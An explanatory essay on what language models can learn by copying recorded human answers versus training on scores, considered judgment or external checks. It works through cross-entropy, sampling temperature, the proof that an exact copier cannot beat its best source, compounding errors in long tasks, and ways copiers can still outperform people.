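# Copying human answers or training toward considered human judgment: what each training target can achieve

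## What a training target is, and what the claim about copying says

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers train the model by showing it examples or grading its output, and gradually adjusting the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. The training target is the set of answers or scores that developers choose to push the model's output toward.

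A developer can choose as a training target the answers people actually gave, the answers they would have reached with more time, help and reflection, or the result of a test that involves no human opinion. The choice matters because AI safety researchers have argued since the 2010s that a model that only copies people may never do better than those people or reason by better rules than theirs.

### How a model learns to copy

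Some puzzles that psychologists use have a tempting wrong answer. For example, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills its cave in 60 days. How long did it take to fill half the cave? The answer is 59 days, because the colony doubles on the last day, but many people halve the 60 and say 30. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, gave about 450 people a selection from 150 puzzles with similar traps. Of the answers, 38 per cent were right, 55 per cent were the tempting wrong ones, and 7 per cent were wrong in some other way.

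Suppose those percentages held for the bats alone, and a model's training text contained thousands of records of people answering the question. During training, the model reads the question and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the record. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy loss, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) defines as minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower this average.

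If we treat each answer as a single token and group the stray answers together, a model that gives "30" a probability of 0.55, "59" a probability of 0.38 and the rest 0.07 has an average loss of about 0.88, the lowest possible. A model that has solved the puzzle and gives "59" a probability of 0.98 and each alternative 0.01 has an average loss of about 2.86. Training would push this second model away from the right answer and toward the human mixture.

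The general result is short. Write *q* for the source's probabilities and *p* for the model's. The cross-entropy is then

H(q, p) = H(q) + D(q‖p),

where H(q) measures the spread in the source's own answers and D(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities lie from the source's. Training cannot touch H(q). As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes, minimising the whole therefore comes down to minimising the divergence, which is zero only when the model matches the source. Truth appears nowhere in the formula. Hanada gives this as the most basic reason why language models make things up: training favours a plausible continuation over a true one.

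Copying means training a model to give the same answers as its human sources, with the same frequencies. A source is a person whose recorded answers are used in the training. An exact match is an idealisation, because most questions appear in the training data once or never, and a real model has to estimate their answer frequencies from similar questions.

The definition covers far more than chatbots. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in *How common is imitation?* (2016) that object recognition systems copy the people who label pictures, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers, although few of the engineers would have called their work imitation. He counted reinforcement learning and game-playing programs as the main exceptions. He worried that copying might stop working at a larger scale, and that developers would then replace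 it or add to it.

After training, someone still has to choose how to draw answers from the learned probabilities, and the setting for this is the sampling temperature, *t*. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the rule for applying it, which is to raise each probability to the power 1/*t* and then rescale the results so that they add up to one. At temperature 1 the learned probabilities stay as they are, and the bat copier answers "59" in 38 per cent of its attempts. At 0.5 it answers "30" in 67 per cent of attempts, "59" in 32 per cent and something else in 1 per cent. As the temperature approaches zero, it comes to give its most probable answer, "30", every time. Lowering the temperature makes the copier worse on this question because most of the sources make the same mistake. Pooling the sources' answers does not remove a mistake of this kind, which is called a shared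 error.

Hagendorff and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran OpenAI's models at temperature 0 on the same puzzles. GPT-3-davinci-003 gave the trap answer in 80 per cent of them and solved 5 per cent, which is more uniformly wrong than people are. This is only an illustration, because the model's training text was not a record of these people answering these puzzles.

### Training on scores

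Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of examples. The model produces its own answer, something grades it, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The calculation is similar to the one for copying. Copying adjusts the model along the gradient of log π(y|x), averaged over the answers in the record, where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x*. The simplest form of reinforcement learning, which Hanada derives, uses the same gradient but multiplies it by the reward R(x, y) and averages over answers the model itself has produced.

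The small change in the formula affects where training ends up. Suppose a program awards one point for "59" and nothing for any other answer, and training starts from the bat copier. In the first round, 38 per cent of the model's attempts earn the point. Training makes those attempts more probable, so the next round contains more of them. Training no longer settles at the human frequencies but, if it continues, moves toward a model that says "59" every time.

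But let people do the scoring, each of them approving whichever answer they would have given, and "30" earns 0.55 points on average against 0.38 for "59". The highest-scoring model now says "30" every time, and is worse than the copier it started from. Reinforcement learning is no protection against human error in itself. It magnifies whatever the scorer prefers. (Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to where it started, so neither of these runs would go quite to the end.)

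### Three targets

So the method and the target of training are separate choices, and the target needs clarifying. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) distinguishes tasks by where the training signal comes from. Sometimes an algorithm can supply it, as with the score in a game of Go. More often, a person performs the task or judges the model's attempt. Some tasks, such as designing a complicated transit system, are too big for a person to perform or judge.

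**Recorded human answers** are what people actually wrote, said or chose. They include web text, picture labels and the example answers that companies pay people to write. They also include quick preference ratings, even though these reach the model as scores. Usually a rater sees two responses and picks the better one, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict that choice. If the rater preferred *y* to *y′*, the reward model's loss is −log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where *r* is the score it assigns and σ converts the difference into a probability. Hanada identifies this as cross-entropy again. The reward model therefore copies raters, including their blind spots. Raters may mark down a correct answer that they cannot follow, or reward a wrong one that looks convincing.

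**Considered human judgment** is what a person would conclude with more time, help and reflection than they had. No archive contains it, so developers can only approximate it. For instance, they can pay people to work longer on each question, or let a person answer with the help of several copies of the current model, a procedure called amplification. The research proposal *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* aims at a similar ideal, the answer a human would give after learning from all the data the model has learned from.

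Training toward considered judgment can use the same cross-entropy loss as copying recorded answers, because a model can learn a considered answer like any other text once someone has written it down. The two targets differ in what counts as a mistake in the data. Suppose the recorded answer is "30", but the same people would answer "59" after ten minutes with a pencil. The "30" is a bad training example for a developer who wants considered judgment, but it needs no correction if the developer wants recorded answers.

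**External checks** test an answer without human judgment. Examples are a game result, a proof checker, and a unit test, which is a small program that checks whether other code behaves as it should. For the bats, a few lines of code that double a number are enough. OpenAI noted in 2018 that most real-world tasks do not lend themselves to an algorithmic signal. Developers have since used such checks to great effect in mathematics and programming, but a program still cannot certify that career advice is good.

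### Where present models stand

Leading developers now use a mixture of training methods. Predicting the next token remains the standard objective for pretraining, the first and largest stage, according to *RLP* (2025), which proposes an addition to that objective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the later stages as further training on selected examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for work such as mathematics and code. It also reports that earlier gains in capability came largely from bigger models and more pretraining, but that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from these later stages and from extra computation when the model is used.

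Much of what models now copy did not come from people. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists synthetic data generated by other models alongside internet text and other datasets, and mentions crowd workers who help through preference selection. Lambert writes that stronger models have largely replaced people as the writers of example answers, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems, but that the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

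Models also do some of the scoring. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that model feedback is easy to scale but may inherit the biases of the judging model. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) compared five candidate graders on 40 medical answers and used the best one in all its experiments. That model's verdicts had an average correlation of 0.71 with the reference judgments (1 would be perfect).

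A model that copies a stronger model may be copying answers that the stronger model learned from external checks rather than from people, and human ability sets no obvious limit on those answers. The argument about copying applies most directly to pretraining on human text and to later training on answers that people write. It needs more care when people choose between answers, because a person can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced.

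### Two claims

The argument contains two claims, which people often run together.

One claim about copying concerns performance. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda written mainly at DeepMind, Leike, Krueger and colleagues wrote that "even a perfect imitator can only perform as well as the source". They noted as an exception that some copiers do surpass people, typically by carrying out human sequences of actions faster, more reliably and with fewer inconsistencies. They concluded that copying is unlikely to stay competitive with other methods in the longer term, though copiers might still serve as research assistants along the way.

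The claim that a copier "cannot exceed" the source refers to a single source, but a language model has millions. At temperature 1, the bat copier is right 38 per cent of the time, which matches the average person but is well below anyone who reliably sees the trick. If the percentages were swapped, so that 55 per cent of people gave the correct answer, "59", the copier would be right every time at temperature 0. It would then do much better than the average person, but at most as well as the best one. The claim has been proved only under particular conditions, and it is false without them.

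A high score from a modern chatbot does not refute the claim either. ChatGPT-4 solved 96 per cent of the puzzles that Hagendorff and colleagues set, against 38 per cent for people, and it still solved 88 per cent when they told it to give the shortest possible answer without reasoning. But OpenAI had trained the ChatGPT models with reinforcement learning from human feedback as well as copying, so we cannot tell from this result what copying alone would have achieved.

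The other claim is that a copier keeps its sources' standards of reasoning. A reasoning standard is a rule for what counts as a good reason or a sound method, such as counting cases before estimating a probability. People who don't know that rule might see that two dice can show eleven different totals, from 2 to 12, and conclude that a 7 has one chance in eleven. The chance is actually one in six, because 6 of the 36 combinations make 7. A model that copies these people without their occasional slips will apply their method more consistently than they do, and so will give the wrong answer more consistently too. If the same people spent an afternoon throwing dice and arguing about the results, some of them would probably notice that 7 comes up much more often than 12. Their considered judgment would then differ from the recorded answers the model copied.

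In *Claude's Constitution*, the document that sets out the character Anthropic wants for its models, Askell and Carlsmith expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because of the human text in its training. This describes where a model starts and leaves open how far later training can move it. Web text is also more varied than the dice example suggests, since it contains the statistician's method as well as the gambler's, and a model trained to copy it can learn both. The claim about standards is strongest for methods that none of the writers had found when they wrote.

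## The upper limit of copying: the proof and its assumptions

The claim that a copier does no better than its source also holds for a copier with many sources. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this in a few lines, though the paper is mostly about how copying models can surpass people. The proof assumes an idealised copier, and a real model that departs from any of its assumptions can end up above the limit or well below it.

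### The proof

Suppose that *k* people answer questions, and write fᵢ(y|x) for the probability that person *i* gives answer *y* to question *x*. For each entry in the training record, one of these people, picked at random with equal chances, answers the question. Answer *y* then follows question *x* in the record with frequency

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x),

which is the average of the people's answer distributions. A copier that reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy loss matches these frequencies, so it is equal to f̄.

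Now give every answer a score r(x, y), for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected score of a person or a model *f* on a test is

R(f) = the average over test questions *x* of Σ_y f(y|x) r(x, y).

The probabilities enter this formula only as multipliers of fixed scores. Expected score is therefore linear in them, and averaging several people's probabilities also averages their expected scores:

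R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ).

The copier's score is an average of its sources' scores, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. So at least one source does as well as the copier or better, whatever the test and however we score it (Zhang and colleagues, Proposition 1).

If one person is right 70 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, and each gives 50 of every 100 recorded answers, then 35 + 25 = 60 of those answers are right. The copier is therefore right 60 per cent of the time, ten points more than the weaker person and ten points less than the stronger one. Adding an equal share of answers from a third person who is right 90 per cent of the time raises the copier to 70 per cent, but it is now 20 points behind the best person. The copier can match the best person only if all of them are equally accurate.

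An "answer" here can be a whole essay. The loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so an exact copier also matches the frequencies of complete texts. It starts an essay as one of its sources might and, as the text makes the source clearer, continues in that source's manner. It therefore combines a strong source's opening with a weak source's ending no more often than this happens in the record.

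Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the limit in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew a fixed fraction of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. They then trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on paragraphs the experts generated. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the fraction each expert knew.

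### Dropping the assumptions

The proof assumes that the copier has unlimited data and can represent any function. Real records are too sparse for an exact match, even in a narrow field. Zhang and colleagues point out that chess has so many possible games that a record is unlikely to cover the positions that arise after about move 15. Without enough data, the copier no longer equals the average of its sources, and the proof no longer applies. The copier may combine what different sources knew and do better than any of them, or make mistakes that none of them would make.

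Another assumption is that the sources contribute equally. Suppose instead that the 70 per cent source writes three quarters of the record. The copier is then right 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 50 = 65 per cent of the time. If that source writes the whole record, the copier is right 70 per cent of the time. As long as the shares are the same for every question, the copier's accuracy stays between that of its worst source and that of its best. Zhang and colleagues thought that unequal sampling might make it possible to exceed the limit, but left the analysis to later work.

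Abreu and colleagues supplied part of that analysis by letting the shares vary with the question, so that sources no longer answer every kind of question equally often. Imagine a lawyer and a cryptographer who are each right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 30 per cent in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from the two fields, both score 60 per cent. A copier of the two also scores 60 per cent if they answer everything equally often. But if each of them writes 90 per cent of the answers in their own field, the copier is right

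0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 30 = 84 per cent

of the time in both fields. It beats both people by 24 points, at temperature 1 and with no training beyond copying.

The general condition for two sources *a* and *b* is as follows. Let g(a|x) be the share of answers to question *x* that come from *a*, and r_x(a) the expected score of *a* on that question. The copier's lead over *a* on the question is g(b|x)(r_x(b) − r_x(a)), and its lead over *b* is g(a|x)(r_x(a) − r_x(b)). To beat both sources on the test, the copier needs both leads to be positive on average. Adding them gives

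E[(r_x(a) − r_x(b))(g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0.

For the copier to beat both *a* and *b*, people must tend to answer more of the questions they are better at. If the shares are the same for every question, the copier can beat only the source that is worse overall, so it cannot beat both.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If one source is better at everything and also writes more of the record, the condition is met, but the copier still does worse than that source, as in the 65 per cent example. The copier also still has a limit, though a higher one, because on any single question it does no better than the best person who answered it. A copier of the lawyer and the cryptographer could be right at most 90 per cent of the time.

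This probably describes web text better than the original assumption does, since lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. How much it improves a real model depends on how many non-experts also write about the subject. On subjects where everybody has an opinion, the shares may hardly favour experts.

The proof also assumes that the model draws its answers at temperature 1. At a lower temperature, the model no longer reproduces the average, which is how two of Zhang and colleagues' chess models outplayed everyone in their training data.

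Finally, the proof assumes that the copier gets no information about which answers are good. Suppose a program deletes every wrong answer from the record of our two sources before training. The copier now matches a record of right answers only, and is right every time on questions that either person sometimes got right. The model still learns by copying, but deleting the wrong answers has changed its training target. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* that a copier has no means of improving on a flawed expert without a reward or some other correcting signal. Their algorithm follows the expert's example while that helps, and switches to learning from rewards when it estimates that it can do better alone.

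A developer can sometimes extract part of this signal from the record itself. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats each person's recorded actions as a mixture of optimal and suboptimal behaviour in unknown proportions. The software learns to predict which person took a given action. If the people differ in skill, some kinds of action appear mostly in the records of skilled people, and the software uses this pattern to estimate each person's skill and the quality of each action. A model then trains by reinforcement learning on the estimated scores. In simulated control tasks, it did about as well as methods trained only on the optimal actions, even when every source had acted optimally just 5 to 15 per cent of the time.

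The method sorts actions into two groups but doesn't identify which group is the good one, so it still needs an expert to judge at least one example. That judgment supplies a little information about quality from outside the record.

### Small errors in long tasks

Unlike an exact copier, a real copier makes mistakes of its own, and in a long task these can lower its performance disproportionately. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the bound on a copier's shortfall grows with the square of the task's length.

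Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a quick way to see why. Suppose a task has *T* steps, the copier departs from its source with probability ε at each step, and after one mistake it fails at every remaining step. The first mistake comes at step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the copier then loses T − t + 1 steps, including the step with the mistake. Multiplying each loss by its probability and summing over all steps gives an expected loss of at most T²ε, and never more than *T*.

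With one mistake per thousand steps, a copier loses about 4.9 steps on average in a 100-step task and about 18.8 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If the copier could recover at once and lost only one step per mistake, the average losses would be only 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

Copiers have trouble recovering from mistakes because their sources rarely needed to. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart by copying a person, on a track that floats in space. Training on more of the person's laps did not reduce how often the program fell off. The laps were all similar and showed little about how to get back to the middle from the edge. In Super Mario Bros., the source was a planning program that always jumped well before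 it reached an obstacle. The copier often got stuck against an obstacle, a position its source had never been in.

The remedy, called DAgger, lets the model play, asks the person it copies what they would have done in each situation it reached, including those its own mistakes led to, and adds those answers to the training data. After 15 rounds, each adding one lap of data, the kart no longer fell off the track, even though the model was still copying the same person.

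Whether a copier's error must grow with the square of the task's length depends on the assumptions. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that in the worst case it does for every learner, even one that can question the source along the way. But their worst case allows the source to follow a different rule at every step, so practice at one step doesn't help with the next. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied copiers that use one rule throughout and train with logarithmic loss, the cross-entropy loss used for language models. If the range of possible models includes the source, and the total reward for a task stays within fixed limits regardless of its length, the number of demonstrations needed does not depend on length.

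Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game were consistent with this, and simplified tests on text gave roughly the same result. But people do not always act the same way in the same situation. Foster and colleagues found that when the demonstrations come from a source like this and every step carries its own reward, the number of demonstrations may again have to grow with the square of the length, unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

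A robot's copying error can grow much faster than the square of the task's length. A language model chooses from a finite list of tokens and can often match its source's choice exactly, but a robot arm has to pick an angle or a force from a continuous range and will always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error of a simple copier can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps small disturbances by itself. A simple copier is one whose action varies smoothly with its situation, apart from noise that is the same everywhere. Robots that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this exponential growth in the paper's hard example. So can a copier whose source has demonstrated a wide enough range of situations, because it has seen what to do when slightly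 off course.

Language models have a related weakness. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked them to keep a running total as words came in. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *t* steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake, and at 99.9 per cent, about 693.

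The models did worse than we would expect from this arithmetic, because their accuracy fell as the task went on. Qwen3-32B almost never failed at the first step, but within 15 steps its chance of having made no mistakes had fallen below 50%. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into a model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes afterwards, and larger models were no more resistant.

Sinha and colleagues suspect that next-token prediction is responsible. A model that has learned how texts usually continue will continue an error-filled text with more errors. If they are right, the model is faithfully copying the kind of record it seems to be in. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not show the effect.

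### When the copier cannot do what its source does

A copier may also be physically or computationally unable to repeat what its source did, in which case its closest imitation can be of the source's failures. Christiano's example, in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, is a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person succeeds in 95 per cent of trials, taking about 3 seconds, and in the other 5 per cent the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks but can knock the pile over almost exactly as the person does, so the failure is what it can imitate most closely.

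To find the best copy, we need a measure of closeness. Write *q* for the person's probabilities and *p* for the robot's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence has two directions,

D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q) and D(q‖p) = Σ q ln(q/p),

where the sums run over the possible outcomes.

| | Person | Robot that always fails | Robot that always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks in 3 seconds | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
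| Stacks in 10 seconds | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pile collapses | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| D(p‖q) | – | ln 20 ≈ 3.0 | infinite |
| D(q‖p) | – | infinite | infinite |

D(p‖q) penalises the robot for doing things the person rarely does. The person fails one time in twenty, so a robot that always fails has a divergence of 1 × ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0. The person never succeeds slowly, so if the robot ever does, the sum contains a positive number divided by zero and the divergence is infinite. Failing every time is the only behaviour with a finite score, so it is the best copy by this measure.

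The result would change little if the zero in the table were a small positive number. If the person took 10 seconds in one trial out of a thousand, the robot's closest copy would divide its attempts between collapsing and slow stacking in the person's ratio of 50 to 1, so it would still fail 98 per cent of the time.

Ordinary supervised learning uses D(q‖p), which penalises the robot for *not* doing what the person does. The person stacks the blocks in 3 seconds 95 per cent of the time and the robot never does, so the sum contains 0.95 × ln(0.95/0). This is infinite whatever else the robot does, so a useful robot and a useless one get the same score. Guarantees based on this divergence then no longer limit how far the robot falls short. For example, *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) shows that a copier's shortfall is at most a constant times the square root of this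 divergence, where the constant depends on the size of the rewards and the length of the task.

In practice, software usually keeps a model's probabilities slightly above zero. Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of a fast success that training cannot change. The loss is then finite, and training can reduce only one part of it, −0.05 ln *f*, where *f* is the robot's chance of failing. This part shrinks as *f* grows. Slow success never occurs in the record, so making it more likely does not lower the loss, and this direction also favours a robot that fails almost every time.

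If the record said only whether the blocks ended up stacked, the robot could succeed 95 per cent of the time at its own pace, and both divergences would be zero. To choose that simpler record, somebody has to decide that the time does not matter and the collapse does. That decision depends on what the stacking is for, which a record of movements does not show. Christiano points out that the person never shows the behaviour we want from the robot. He considers it sensible to fall back on scoring either the outcome or how well the robot reproduces the intended behaviour. He also thinks the example weakens the safety appeal of copying, because nothing guarantees that an imperfect copier will do only what its user would do.

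Something similar can happen with text if people multiply six-digit numbers on a calculator and write down only the results. A model that cannot do the multiplication in a single step might still get it right by writing out the working. But the text it learns from contains no working, so training pushes it toward stating a plausible number straight away. Its answers would look just like the people's but would usually be wrong.

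Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis built an algorithm for learners that cannot repeat their expert's moves. In their illustration, the expert moves along the rows and columns of a grid, while the learner can only move diagonally. The algorithm detects steps that the learner cannot take and looks for positions that both can reach by their own routes. When the learner also had rewards that defined its goal, it learned up to 64 per cent faster with this algorithm than with the methods they compared it with.

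## Getting better answers out of a model that copies people

A model trained only on human output can still give better answers than the people it copies. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) distinguishes several meanings of "better". The model might make smaller errors than the average person, the average of everyone's answers, the best single person, or, hardest of all, whoever is best on each question.

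Cunningham described five ways copying could beat people: averaging out noise, drawing on specialists, filling gaps between what different people know, starting from better prior assumptions, and using knowledge that people have but cannot put into words. He argued that the first two are enough for everything except the hardest standard.

### Removing random error

An exact copier's probabilities are like the result of an election in which each source has one vote and may split it among several answers. At temperature 1, the model draws a vote at random. Close to temperature 0, it almost always gives the winning answer.

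Zhang and colleagues proved that a copier outperforms its best source at a low enough temperature if and only if the most common answers score higher over the whole test than that source does. This can happen even with a single source. Suppose a person answers questions with ten options, guessing at random nine times out of ten and otherwise giving the right answer. They are right 19 per cent of the time and choose each wrong option 9 per cent of the time. The right answer is their most common one, so a copier of this person is right every time at a low temperature.

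In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained small models, with 50 million parameters each, on games that people had played on the website Lichess. Each game was a string of characters, and the models learned to predict the next character. The training data included the moves and the final result, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those rated up to 1300, and a third from those rated up to 1500.

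Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, 100 at each of three levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, higher than every player in their training data, but at a temperature of 1 they did not outperform those players.

The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. A weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then make one terrible move. If different players go wrong in different positions, the vote removes most of these blunders. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions.

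The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. In common positions, the moves in this model's training data were indeed less varied than those in the other two sets, but three data sets are not much evidence. None of the models finished clearly above 1500, so that may simply be the most that such a small model could manage without seeing the board.

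Chess models that copy people have since become stronger. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a 210-million-parameter model on about a billion games between players rated at least 1800. The model always plays the legal move it scores highest, and it reached a rating of 1837 against a strength-limited Stockfish. Further training on players rated at least 2200 raised this to 1890. These ratings are on Stockfish's scale rather than Lichess's, so we can't tell from them whether the model surpassed the players it copied. Badanin also mentions a model of similar size that learned from Stockfish's move evaluations and reached 2895 on Lichess. The scales differ, but a gap this large suggests that the training target limits the models that copy people more than network size does.

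Abreu and colleagues call this mechanism skill denoising and tested it with their simulated experts, who made independent mistakes about invented facts. With 100 experts who each knew 20 per cent of the facts, the model answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly at temperature 0. About 20 experts agreed on the right answer to a typical question, while the other 80 mostly disagreed.

With long answers, lowering the temperature and holding a vote can give different results. Suppose a model has four ways to begin a calculation. It uses one of them 40 per cent of the time, and that one always leads to a wrong answer. It uses each of the other three 20 per cent of the time, and they all lead to the right answer. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable first step, so it is always wrong. If we instead draw many complete solutions at temperature 1 and count the final answers,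 the right one wins with about 60 per cent of the vote. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes this kind of voting as the standard approach in competition mathematics.

### When the sources share a mistake

Voting helps only when the wrong votes are divided. Suppose 35 per cent of people answer a question correctly. The other 65 per cent might be spread evenly over 13 wrong answers, or all give the same one. The table shows how often a copier would be right in each case.

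| Temperature | 13 wrong answers, 5% each | One wrong answer, 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 22% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 8% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

The sources are equally accurate in both columns, but at a low temperature the copier is always right in one and always wrong in the other. Taking more votes also makes the shared error worse. A majority of five answers is right 24 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for a single answer.

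Most real cases lie somewhere between these extremes. *Model Capability Dominates* gives a formula for how much a vote is worth when errors are correlated,

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where *N* is the number of attempts and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent ones, and no number of attempts is ever worth more than 3.3. An obvious remedy is to tell each attempt to use a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. This did not help. Changes to the prompts moved the score by about 2 points at most, while switching from a weaker model to a stronger one gained 8.

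Combining different models may not help either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice legal questions to 15 models. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, so the vote missed many right answers that were available.

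*Beyond Sharpening* (2026) describes a way to measure this for a single model by dividing its errors into those that a lower temperature removes, those that a majority vote of 16 attempts removes, those that someone with the answer key could remove by picking a correct attempt, and those that remain because all 16 attempts are wrong. Only the first two kinds can be fixed without outside information. On our question with one popular wrong answer, at least one of 16 attempts would be right 99.9 per cent of the time, so nearly all the error is of the third kind.

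Training itself may favour the truth, even before anyone lowers the temperature. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. An exact copier would divide its probability equally between the two. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59 per cent of the probability, measured against every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution.

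When the errors came from one false rule, applied consistently to every problem of a type, the largest model gave the correct solution 48.8 per cent of the time. It had learned the false rule as readily as the true one. A false rule of a different design did slightly worse than the true one, so consistency does not fully explain the result, and two experiments meant to confirm an explanation based on data compression failed to do so. Still, the result fits the arithmetic of voting, which removes scattered errors fairly easily but not systematic ones.

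### Choosing the right expert

A model can avoid some shared errors if the people who make them write little about the subject. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection, and it could let a model that copies a lawyer and a cryptographer outperform both of them.

To test this, they divided their invented facts into 5,000 topics and gave each simulated expert a different accuracy on each topic. An expert knew only 1 per cent of all the facts in one set of experiments and 10 per cent in another. With enough experts who kept closely to the topics they knew, the model became almost perfectly accurate. It did worse when the researchers made the experts stray further from those topics.

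Cunningham thinks this explains much of why language models work so well. A model trained on web text answers questions about water like a hydrologist because hydrologists write a lot about water, but it also answers questions about astrology like an astrologer. In October 2023, he asked GPT-4 for some characteristics of Virgos, and it listed them as if they were facts. On subjects where the people who write the most are the least accurate, such as conspiracy theories, a model that copies people could do worse than the average person.

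### Combining what different people know

The mechanisms described so far all need somebody to have given the right answer. Cunningham's formal model shows how a copier could answer a question that none of its sources can. Suppose the world contains three unknown numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. Ann has learned that

a + b + c = 10 and a − b + c = 4,

so she can work out that *b* is 3. Bob has learned that

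a + b + c = 10 and a + b − c = 6,

so he can work out that *c* is 2. Neither of them can calculate a − b − c. A model that learns from both of their records can work out that *a* is 5 and that the answer is 0.

This works because Ann and Bob wrote down only what they had observed. Now suppose they also write down their best guesses about everything else. Ann knows that *a* and *c* add up to 7 and guesses that each is 3.5. Bob knows that *a* and *b* add up to 8 and guesses that each is 4. Ann would then answer −3 to the new question and Bob would answer −2. Cunningham conjectures that a copier would learn the average of their beliefs, which gives −2.5. It would also give 3 for *a* − *b* + *c*, which Ann knows is 4, because it averages her knowledge with Bob's guesses.

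Abreu and colleagues call this third mechanism skill generalization, and they found it harder to achieve than the others. They trained a billion-parameter language model on facts from separate topics, each known to a different expert, and then asked it questions that joined two facts from different topics. One such question would be where a person's employer has its headquarters, when one expert knows who the employer is and another knows where it is based.

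The model had learned the individual facts almost perfectly and had trained on 80,000 examples of joined facts from within a single topic. It still answered only 34 per cent of the new questions correctly, against 20 per cent for a simple guessing strategy. Rewording the individual facts during training raised the score to 37 per cent, and letting the model write out the intermediate fact before it answered raised it to over 60 per cent. Once the model has written "the employer is Acme", it only has to recall where Acme is based, which one of its sources knew.

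So the model contained more knowledge than it could use in a single step. But the experiment covers only the simplest kind of combination, in which the two facts fit together in a way the model has seen many times. It does not test whether a model can find a new method of reasoning, and Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe their chess result as removing errors rather than producing new abstract reasoning.

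### Prompting for a better author

A prompt can also change which people the model copies, since a text that begins like an expert's work should continue like one. For example, after further training on written descriptions of playing styles, Badanin's chess model could follow requests about how to play, and one prompt raised the share of games in which it castled queenside from 13 to 94 per cent.

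In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) considered using prompts in this way to get research out of a language model. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution, which is a reasonable prediction of what an article with that title would say. When they added that the text was a technical report from ARC, the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution.

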